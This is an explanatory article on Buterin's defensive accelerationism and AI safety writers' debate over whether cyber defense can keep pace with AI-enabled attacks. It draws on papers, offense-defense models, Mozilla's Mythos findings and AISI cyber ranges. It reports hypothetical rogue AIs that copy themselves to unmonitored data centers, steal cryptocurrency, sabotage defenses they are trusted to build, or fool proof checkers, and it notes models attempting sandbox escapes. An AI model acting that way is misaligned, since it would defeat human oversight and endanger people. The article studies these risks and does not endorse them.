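# Defensive accelerationism and AI safety writers on whether cyber defense can keep pace with AI

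## 2023: Buterin's essay and the overview of catastrophic AI risks

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a philosophy of technology that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in November 2023. Buterin holds that society should speed up technologies that protect people, without concentrating power. He includes computer security among them. The field also worries AI safety writers, meaning researchers and authors whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI, because they expect AI to make cyberattacks easier and more destructive. The dispute is over whether defenders can keep pace with attackers who use AI, and whether good defenses will reach the systems that need them in time.

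The defensive accelerationist and AI safety camps overlap. Buterin thinks AI could cause human extinction, and the people he thanked for reviewing his essay include Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent in AI safety. AI safety writers were also asking for better cyber defense before the term d/acc existed.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and the offense-defense balance

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, as a serious flaw that nobody noticed for years. It was in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of websites relied on. A visitor's computer could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server did not check the claimed length, so it returned the message plus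 whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys.

A program that sends such a request and collects the reply is an exploit. The patch, or fix, added the missing check and was easy to write, but every operator of an affected server had to install it. In the meantime, anyone who read the published fix could see where to attack. Patch lag is the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and the installation of its fix on affected systems.

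The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend, given similar resources. Heartbleed suggests why nobody can judge that balance from a tool alone. A program that searches code for missing checks helps the maintainers if they run it first and the patch spreads quickly, but otherwise it helps attackers.

This matters for differential technology development, the policy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Buterin takes the idea from effective altruist writing and builds d/acc on it. The physicist Michael Nielsen expects attempts to sort technologies this way to go badly. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he points out that many nuclear-armed countries describe their weapons as defensive, and that most technologies serve both purposes. Buterin accepts that some cases will be unclear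 and replies that ambiguity at the edges does not refute a principle. His reply is reasonable for vaccines but weaker for software that finds flaws in other software, where the ambiguity between offense and defense is central.

### "My techno-optimism"

Buterin published his essay, "My techno-optimism", on November 27, 2023. A month earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto in praise of technology and free markets, and an online movement known as effective accelerationism, or e/acc, had been gaining followers with a similar message. *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023), a Fortune column, describes the 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen that endorses much of the manifesto but calls for more caution on AI. Buterin agrees that overcautious regulation causes deaths, and he thinks even a decade of delay in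 technology does enormous harm. But he disagrees with e/acc about the direction technology should take. He argues that the profit motive alone will not lead to the right technologies, and that people enthusiastic about military technology are betting that the strongest country will stay a good one.

Buterin's argument drew on events at OpenAI, whose board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, days earlier and then had to take him back. Buterin saw the board as five unaccountable people acting on secret information, and he saw the same weakness in many plans for making AI safe, which give a small group extreme power and rely on that group to use it well. He had also run nine polls asking whether people would prefer advanced AI to be controlled by a single organization or delayed by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen objected that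 Buterin's online followers tend to dislike central control, so the polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

Buterin's alternative is to build defenses that nobody needs permission to use. He divides them into four domains:

- Large-scale physical defense, where he cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail.
- Biological defense, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and faster vaccines.
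- Cyber defense, which covers attacks where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is.
- Info defense, which covers scams and misinformation, where they often cannot agree.

All four rest on a political claim that places where defense is easy stay freer. Buterin's main example is Switzerland, a decentralized democracy protected by mountains. He adds the stateless peoples of upland Southeast Asia, who had similar protection, and contrasts both with the open Eurasian steppe, where conquest was easy and government harsh. These are a few selected cases, and a skeptic could find mountainous tyrannies. The argument for computers is more direct and does not depend on the history. If the internet is secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to hunt down each hacker.

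### What the essay proposes for computers

Buterin grants that computer security is in a terrible state but argues that people underrate its progress. Anyone able to break into the right wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Thieves have taken plenty, yet most of the money has stayed where it was for over a decade. This is better evidence than it may look, since any hacker in the world could try for that reward. But people with a fortune in a digital wallet have a stronger incentive to guard it than a water utility running old software has to guard its systems, and the thieves of that decade did not have strong AI.

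He then lists recent improvements. Phones now contain secure chips, effectively smaller computers with their own operating systems, which can protect secrets even after an attacker has taken over the rest of the phone. Developers are exploring ways to put crypto wallets on these chips. Much software, including Adobe Photoshop, has also moved into the browser, with help from WebAssembly, a format that lets demanding programs run there. Browsers sandbox programs, running them with so few permissions that a program's failure cannot harm the rest of the system. For example, a program in a browser cannot open arbitrary files on the user's computer.

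Some operating systems put security first throughout. Buterin finds GrapheneOS for phones very usable and QubesOS for desktop computers somewhat less so. He also welcomes the shift from passwords, which people forget and attackers can eavesdrop on, to logins that require a physical device. Most of these measures work even when the software has flaws, because they limit what an attacker gains from any one flaw. They still depend on the barrier that contains the attacker, and Buterin notes that browsers have flaws too.

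Buterin thinks power shifts to large companies where defenses are weak. The fight against spam has left email with a few big providers, and running an independent mail server is now very hard. Websites require logins and block people who use VPNs, services that hide where a user is connecting from. Once most traffic passes through a few central points, whoever runs them can spy on people or shut them out.

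Buterin then turns to blockchains, his own field. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single company controls it. People can hold money on it without trusting a bank, and because using it costs money, it can make spam and fake accounts expensive. Some wallets offer social recovery, which lets owners who lose their keys regain access with help from people they trust. Buterin pairs blockchains with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing anything else. A woman could use the digital signature in her passport to prove that she is a citizen of some country and has not already registered, without revealing which citizen she is. A website could then keep out bots without collecting names or banning whole countries. An application called Zupass already did something similar for event tickets, first for hundreds of users and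 then for thousands.

The list contains no AI-powered defenses. Elsewhere in the essay Buterin imagines AIs trading in prediction markets, but he wrote about AI that guards or repairs software only later, and made his case for proving software correct later still. The cyber section doesn't include AI-powered attackers either. Its adversaries are hackers, spammers and the operators of central choke points. The 2023 essay does not argue that software can hold out against a very capable AI, a position Buterin took later.

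Nielsen observed that safety and security are partly public goods, which markets undersupply, and that Buterin never specifies how to change the market to make them more profitable. His example is the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines, who captured almost none of the value they created. OpenSSL had the same problem, because it was free and no single user had much reason to pay for checking it.

### Cyberattacks in the 2023 overview

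Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. They published their overview in June 2023, five months before Buterin's essay. They wrote it for a general audience and grouped catastrophic risks by four sources: malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organizations, and rogue AIs that people can no longer control. They discussed cyberattacks mainly under competitive races, as part of military competition.

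Hendrycks and colleagues name six ways in which AI could strengthen cyberattacks. It could let people without much skill carry them out. It could also make attacks more successful by finding more critical vulnerabilities in a target, larger by running millions of systems in parallel, and faster by finding new routes into a system. Attacks could become stealthier if AI helps intruders evade detection or cover their tracks, and more potent if intruders use them to hijack AI-controlled weapons. The paper was written in mid-2023, when there was little to measure, and it presents all six as possibilities without supporting measurements.

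*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that an attacker who controls a plant's computers could overheat components or lock valves until pressure builds up and causes an explosion. Its real-world example is from 2015, when a Russian military unit broke into Ukraine's power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. That attack shows that hackers can reach a power grid, but not how much AI would add to the threat. The paper extrapolates from an outage of a few hours to danger for billions of people.

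"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" makes its most distinctive argument about identifying attackers. It argues that attacks that wreck infrastructure are rare partly because few besides states can carry them out, and a state that does so commits an act of war and risks a military response. If AI lets attackers hide who they are, the threat of retaliation weakens, and the victim might strike back at the wrong country. Automation makes this worse. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a program to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, with the suggestion that it might one day retaliate automatically too. With such systems on several sides, a false alarm could grow into a war before anyone had time to intervene. Better cyber defenses would help here only by making successful attacks rarer.

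Hendrycks and colleagues write that it is "unclear" whether AI will be more effective for cyber offense or cyber defense. Their warnings about frequent attacks and geopolitical turbulence depend on offense gaining more. They are more definite about bioweapons, where they say "the attacker has the advantage" because a pathogen can spread around the world before anyone mounts a defense. The omicron variant of Covid-19 had infected a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its detection.

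"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also discusses cyberattacks under its other sources of risk. In a fictional story about a careless AI company, an inexperienced hacker uses the company's model to get further into a large bank's network than any hacker before. The company blocks that one trick and releases a stronger model, which terrorists use to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems. The paper also suggests that a rogue AI could copy itself to poorly monitored data centers and fund itself by stealing cryptocurrency, as North Korea already does, taking billions of dollars. Buterin, by contrast, is impressed by how much cryptocurrency remains in wallets despite such thefts.

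### Remedies, and an earlier call for defensive AI

The overview recommends restricting access to dangerous models to limit misuse in general. Companies would keep these models on their own servers, check who their customers are, and release a model openly only after showing that it poses minimal risk of catastrophe. Developers would be legally liable for harm. To counter races, the overview recommends safety regulation, agreements between countries, human control over decisions such as nuclear launches and perhaps, eventually, public control of general-purpose AI. It also recommends "AI for cyberdefense", in a short paragraph that proposes using deep learning to detect intruders, malicious programs and software behaving oddly.

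In 2023, then, the AI safety writers asked for AI-powered cyber defense, while Buterin's list had none. They had been asking for some time. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a machine learning research agenda, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) gave the same six ways automated attacks could improve. They reasoned that security works by making attacks take more effort, and that this fails if attackers gain many options that take almost none. They wrote that attackers "may gain the upper hand", which gives offense more of an advantage than the 2023 overview does, though they called the severity of the risk speculative.

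"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) proposed research on techniques that are "clearly defensive". These included machine learning that detects intruders, impersonators and programs sending data they should not, and that predicts the next phase of an attack early enough to be useful. Machine learning would also find vulnerabilities in code and patch them. Finding vulnerabilities is not clearly defensive by itself, as Heartbleed illustrates, so the proposal depends on the patching. Still, the paper applied differential technology development to computer security two years before Buterin coined d/acc, and its lead author went on to write the overview of catastrophic risks.

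The main disagreement in 2023 was over who should have access to the most powerful models. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose releasing them openly. In their ideal world, extremely dangerous systems either do not exist or are controlled by a democratically accountable body. Buterin doubts that people would trust any such body, and asks whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research, combined with compulsory open source for everything less advanced, might be more popular. But the overview also has a section on concentration of power, which warns that keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority could pave the way for a lasting totalitarian regime.

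### Only one try

Buterin's optimism draws on a pattern in which one generation of technology causes a problem and the next one fixes it. London's air is far cleaner than it was during the deadly smog of 1952, acid rain has declined, and the ozone layer is recovering. He insists that none of this was automatic, since governments had to negotiate the Montreal Protocol before the ozone layer could recover. An early objection was that people had years to fix these problems while the damage continued, but nobody would be left to fix a technology whose first failure killed everyone.

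Hendrycks and colleagues had made a related point to people who expect to switch off a dangerous AI when necessary. They argued that there could be very little time to act after noticing the danger, as when someone detects a gas leak in a rocket that is about to explode. Nielsen put the problem more generally in an update a day after his first notes. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he calls it a good start that leaves out the main problem of how to avoid learning them.

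This objection matters little for ordinary hacking, because computer security normally works by repairing failures after they happen. Operators patched Heartbleed after it was discovered, and Ukraine restored its electricity the same day hackers cut it. The objection matters much more for an attack that does lasting damage to many essential systems at once, or for an AI that escapes and copies itself to machines where nobody can delete it.

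Buterin does not claim that the pattern covers AI, which he describes as "fundamentally different from other tech", a new type of mind that might displace humans as the dominant species. A nuclear war or an artificial pandemic would leave some islands of civilization, he writes, while a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. He concedes that his four defensive domains do not yet address superintelligent AI. His tentative answer is to build tools that extend human thinking, then brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps in the end to merge humans with machines. He doubts that many rival AIs would hold each other in check, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead very quickly. He sees nothing that could restore the balance once AIs are more powerful than humans.

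## 2024 and 2025: the dispute over time and over who has the strongest AI

The objection to his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety writers. They argued that human-level AI looks about three years away, with superintelligence perhaps three years after that, so governments also have to slow the dangerous work down. If strong AI were fifty years away, they said, people could concentrate on building defenses. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin conceded that his first essay had no specific plan for slowing dangerous work, and set out the regulation he would support if the risk is high and superintelligence could be five years away.

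### Liability and a pause button

Buterin starts with liability, which lets people sue over damage they suffer. He would put it first on users, because they decide what an AI does, and then on the companies that offer or build it, because many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He would also hold owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, and uses to do catastrophic harm. This would give a water utility a reason to pay for security before anyone attacked it. It also partly answers Nielsen's earlier complaint that Buterin never explained how to make defense profitable. But Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he admits that liability does not solve that problem.

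If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. A component in each industrial AI chip would let it run only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could quietly exempt their own army. The scheme would not cover laptops or phones.

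He calls both measures stopgaps because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, and controlling only large machines will no longer work by then. He therefore considers a pause useful only if people use it to build something that lasts, and his candidates are cyber defense, biological defense and info defense.

Buterin had already faced a more pessimistic version of the objection in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. The computer scientist Wei Dai had argued that AI will speed up every branch of technology, and that a single branch favoring attackers could be enough to kill everyone. Buterin replied that strong defenses elsewhere can compensate for one such branch. He said that cannons made castles useless, yet it is unclear whether warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. His example is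 about conquest, which leaves survivors who can adapt, so it only partly answers a worry about extinction. Buterin agreed that the transition could be rocky. He also said that fixing cybersecurity would rule out every doom scenario in which a superintelligence hacks its way to power.

### Power grids and water plants

In 2023, Hendrycks and his coauthors wrote that it was unclear whether AI would help cyber offense or defense more. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) were firmer about critical infrastructure, where they think attackers have significant advantages. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

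They describe how hackers could make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes. The resulting power surges would burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. At a water treatment plant, attackers could falsify sensor readings so that nobody noticed a dangerous mixture, or halt filtration at key moments. As in the 2023 overview, they worry that AI will let far less capable groups carry out operations that now take a state or highly skilled operatives. Their example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

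They think defense is slow in these places because of patch lag, which can last years or even decades. Some plants cannot stop running to install an update. Others use software whose maker no longer exists, or need an old version because their other equipment works with nothing else. They contrast this with Google's Chrome browser, which receives frequent updates and can be more resilient. They explain the lag but do not count the affected plants, and the thermostat attack is hypothetical.

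The contrast with Chrome explains some of the disagreement with Buterin. His 2023 examples of progress were mostly phones and browsers, where software is easiest to update, while those who disagree with him were looking at the software that is hardest to update. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of the subject, concludes that defining a single offense-defense balance for the whole field is probably not feasible or even desirable.

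Hendrycks and his two co-authors propose to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states, much as governments do with enriched uranium. Governments would track advanced chips, and companies would guard their model weights, the files that contain a trained AI. The strategy keeps the customer checks and developer liability of the 2023 overview, and adds government tests of the safeguards. Vetted researchers could use abilities that companies withhold from anonymous accounts. Like Buterin, Hendrycks and his co-authors see this as a way to buy time, which they hope policymakers will use to make infrastructure more resilient.

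Like Buterin, they also suggest chips that need regular cryptographic permission to keep working. But they want to disable stolen or smuggled chips, while he wants a switch that stops everyone equally. They consider a voluntary halt implausible because militaries want the hacking abilities that would trigger it.

Another part of their strategy is hard to reconcile with better cyber defense. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this threat keeps the peace. They want states to get better at sabotage by hacking, so that nobody has to bomb a data center. They say one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. If software became as secure as Buterin hopes, hacking, the mildest form of this deterrence, would largely disappear.

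### Buterin's endgame for software

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with the blogger Scott Alexander and others. It is a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In the worse of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs merge into a system called Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons and drones.

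Buterin replied in July 2025 with *My response to AI 2027*. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters and virus sensors in people's buildings.

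Those biological defenses work only if Consensus-1 cannot hack them and switch them off, so his argument also depends on computer security. He believes the "endgame" there strongly favors defense. He says many people, including professionals, instead see security as hopeless and think the best anyone can do is patch quickly and stockpile software vulnerabilities to deter enemies.

He starts with the number of bugs per thousand lines of code, which has been falling where developers use the best techniques. The trend comes from a survey that he had an AI research tool compile, so it is weak evidence by itself. He adds that sandboxing has spread and that developers are shrinking the part of a system that has to be trustworthy. If only attackers had a superintelligent bug-finder, he argues, they would find many flaws. But if everyone had one, developers would run it automatically on each change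 to their code and remove the flaws before release. An attacker who later ran the same tool on the finished program would find nothing. He had sketched this idea to 80,000 Hours a year earlier.

Buterin allows two exceptions. First, some flaws arise because human intentions are complicated, so a program can do exactly what its code specifies and still not do what people wanted. Second, where security isn't critical, companies will use better tools to write more software, or write it more cheaply, instead of making it safer. He thinks neither exception applies to the main question, which is whether an attacker can take full control of the systems that keep people alive.

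The thermostat attack shows why that line is hard to draw. A million thermostats switching together could damage a power grid, even though each one looks like a cheap gadget that doesn't need strong security. The argument is also about code that developers have yet to release, while the infrastructure that worried Hendrycks runs on decades-old code. Someone would have to replace that code, or find its flaws and install the fixes.

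Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts, but he points out that *AI 2027* describes a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not produce code without such flaws, he argues, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. This is a good reply to the scenario, but it offers little reassurance about the years before such AIs exist. It also assumes that defenders will have access to them. In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warned in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that developers of open-source and infrastructure software may lack access to models like Anthropic's Mythos.

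### How many flaws can remain

A tool that finds nearly every flaw in a program may still miss one, and one may be enough for an attacker. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the developer's tool finds each of them independently with probability 0.99. The chance that it finds all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that it misses at least one. If the tool finds each flaw with probability 0.999, the chance that it misses at least one falls to about 10%.

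Attackers can use a remaining flaw only if they find it. If they run the same tool as the developer and it has the same blind spots, they find nothing, and Buterin's argument holds even though the program is imperfect. If their search is just as good but independent, they will almost certainly find what the developer missed, and the risk stays near 63%. A second, independent search by the developer would cut the risk to about 1%. It would help less with real flaws, because the ones that survive a first search are probably the hardest to find. Sandboxing also helps, because an attacker may then need flaws in two layers at once.

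A similar calculation appears in a paper from before the current generation of AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They modeled the search for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. In a preprint of the paper, N is the number of flaws, and A and D are the numbers that the attacker's and the defender's effort would turn up. As long as neither exceeds N, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

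A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker gets 9 zero-days when each side finds 10 flaws, and 25 when each finds 50. The number then falls to 9 when each finds 90, and to about 1 when each finds 99. At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives the attacker more zero-days, but at high effort the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall, which is much more than twice as good when complete as when half built, because an army can walk around half a wall.

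Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better automated tools as more effort on both sides, which would help attackers at first and defenders later. The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently and that no new flaws appear in the meantime. If automated tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better, so Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect ambiguous. In the long run, they expect defense to win decisively if defenders can find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. This supports both Buterin's view of the endgame and the safety writers' fear of the years before it. The model does not estimate how long that dangerous period would last, and organizations will not all get through it at the same time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about "trailing-edge" organizations rather than firms that will pay heavily for the best defenses.

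The 2019 model assumes that a flaw stops being a danger once the defender finds it, but in practice patches take time to install. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) lets defenders spend separately on discovery and on response. In one example, the best plan when attacks are very cheap is to put all the extra money into faster response. The expected time under compromise is then 0.30 in the model's units and the total cost is 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 for a defender who can improve only discovery. These results depend on the chosen settings, but they suggest that an excellent bug-finder is a poor investment for a utility that takes years to install a fix.

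### Six months, an army and untrustworthy builders

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety writers discuss their work, and answered it point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that a friendly superintelligence could block any particular plan of attack if it prepared carefully, but doubted that one would exist in time. He wrote that AI would be improving so fast by then that a six-month lead would probably be too big. The stronger AI could think of an attack that the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI. He expects that making an AI trustworthy will itself delay a company by more than three months.

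Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, thought a six-month lead seemed fine, because an AI takeover would take years, and so would building physical defenses. He saw this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI development into one project. His point is stronger for robots and factories than for hacking. An AI with a six-month lead could find flaws that everyone else's tools would miss for another six months, and it could exploit them without building anything first.

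Kokotajlo also argued that secure computers would not decide the outcome. Even if no superintelligence could hack France's power grid and networks, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones produced by the American and Chinese economies. Lukas Finnveden, who also works on AI risk, pointed out that Buterin had partly covered this by requiring that local authorities, rather than puppets of Consensus-1, control physical security. But he doubted that police forces with AI could match a national military, and he worried that several hostile AIs might cooperate against humanity. Davidson asked why none of them would side with humans and expose the others. Buterin thinks the defenders would not need a military victory, because a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail could deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose.

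Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a problem that a shorter lead would not solve. In the scenario, the best AIs all belong to one coalition and would design the defenses, so they could withhold any defense that threatened their plans or build a poor version of it. Davidson answered that human experts could catch this by listing the 50 most promising defenses themselves. If the AI had missed a great idea, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo replied that companies today neglect much of what outside experts recommend, and few people conclude that the companies are evil. He granted that it would be different if everyone at the leading company distrusted its AI and wanted defenses.

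People could also check software by demanding a mathematical proof that a program is safe and verifying the proof themselves. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought a superintelligence would defeat this check too, by exploiting bugs in the proof-checking program or by proving something that people misunderstood.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said he had not yet read the essay but had a general question for people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead. Chatbots had apparently driven some users into psychosis, so why had nobody already built an AI that talks people out of it? He added that even after Covid-19, governments had neither shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested massively in fast defenses. Buterin had made much the same complaint to 80,000 Hours, saying that work on vaccines had stalled and hardly anyone was installing air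 filters. His proposal to make equipment owners liable is meant to address this kind of neglect. He accepts that many of his countermeasures are unrealistic on a short timeline today, but relies on the scenario's own assumption that technology will be advancing extremely fast.

Kokotajlo conceded that longer timelines leave more room for defenses, and that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right. He shared Buterin's worry about people who see a single dominant AI as the only way forward, and suspected that a real conflict would be messier than the quick extermination in *AI 2027*. Buterin wants defenses that "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves, and Kokotajlo would prefer that too where possible. But he noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armor. He challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario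 showing who builds the defenses and when, and predicted that the attempt would expose problems.

Buterin and Kokotajlo still disagree about how widely to spread strong AI. Buterin argues that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, so he wants capabilities to spread widely, though he would not speed up the most advanced AI just because it is open source. Kokotajlo thinks offense generally beats defense with AI, and that the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be trustworthy. He wants countries to jointly govern the development of those AIs. Buterin also wants to slow the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he notes that many of the technologies needed to secure computers would help inspectors verify the treaty.

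## 2026: AI that finds software flaws in bulk, and how fast they are fixed

Buterin argued in 2025 that a strong enough bug-finder would end up helping developers more than attackers, but he had no example of one. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced such a tool, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not plan to offer it to the general public, because it was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people.

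Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that an AI model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's account into complete control of the machine. Developers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before the announcement.

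Project Glasswing is a restricted release, meaning that a model with strong cyber abilities goes only to vetted users, usually defenders, before or instead of the public. The first users were eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

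### 271 flaws in Firefox

Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs in version 148 of its Firefox browser with the help of an earlier Claude model. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains how its engineers got useful results from language models after their first experiments produced too many false alarms. They built a harness, a program that gives the model instructions and tools. They told the model that a certain part of the code contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and write a test that triggered it. Because the model could run its own tests, it could discard guesses that failed. Many copies worked in parallel, each on one file. People still had to remove duplicates, judge how serious each bug was, and write, review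 and ship the patches, and more than 100 people contributed code.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary activity, such as visiting a web page, could trigger a high-severity flaw. The rating does not mean that anyone has a working exploit, because Mozilla usually assumes a flaw can be exploited without testing it. An attacker would normally need to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's sandbox and the operating system's protections.

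In April Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the flaws. Besides the 271, Mozilla's own staff found another 111. They found about a third of those 111 with older techniques and another third with models other than Mythos Preview. A well-staffed team can evidently keep up with a tool like this, though Mozilla says it took long days.

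Mozilla had earlier changed Firefox's design to block one way of escaping the sandbox, instead of fixing each such bug as it came in. Mozilla's logs recorded many attempts by the models to escape that way, but the new design stopped them. This supports Buterin's emphasis on containment, although the models found several other holes in the sandbox.

Mozilla writes that "defects are finite" and concludes that defenders can win "decisively". Its reasoning resembles Buterin's. Attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months of expert work looking for a single flaw, but that advantage shrinks if machines can cheaply find everything an expert can. Mozilla saw no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. It does not expect new kinds of bugs that people can't understand, because people designed Firefox in modules that they can reason about.

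That conclusion is too strong to draw from one browser and one model. A later model might find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, and Mozilla acknowledged in May that hidden bugs remained. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case bugs might become harder to find as fast as the tools improve.

### What the models can do to a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than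 either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts between eight and twelve hours, on every attempt. AISI then had too few long tasks to measure the model's limit.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small company. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks had no active defenders and the models started with a foothold inside, so the results were weak evidence of how the models would do against well-protected targets.

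AISI therefore built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that such progress changes the risk calculation for all organizations.

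### How many of the flaws have a fix

Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, but open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a dashboard showing how many flaws it has reported and how many fixes maintainers have released (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with the November figures.

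| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a released patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, the number without one tripled. The 12% probably understates how well maintainers are doing. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, so some describe flaws that do not exist. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

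Another backlog forms before flaws are reported to maintainers. The models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic calls human review the slowest step.

Anthropic reported in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the most serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. By the time of the update, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slow cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies using a publicly available Claude model on their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies repairing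 their own software, without having to go through volunteers.

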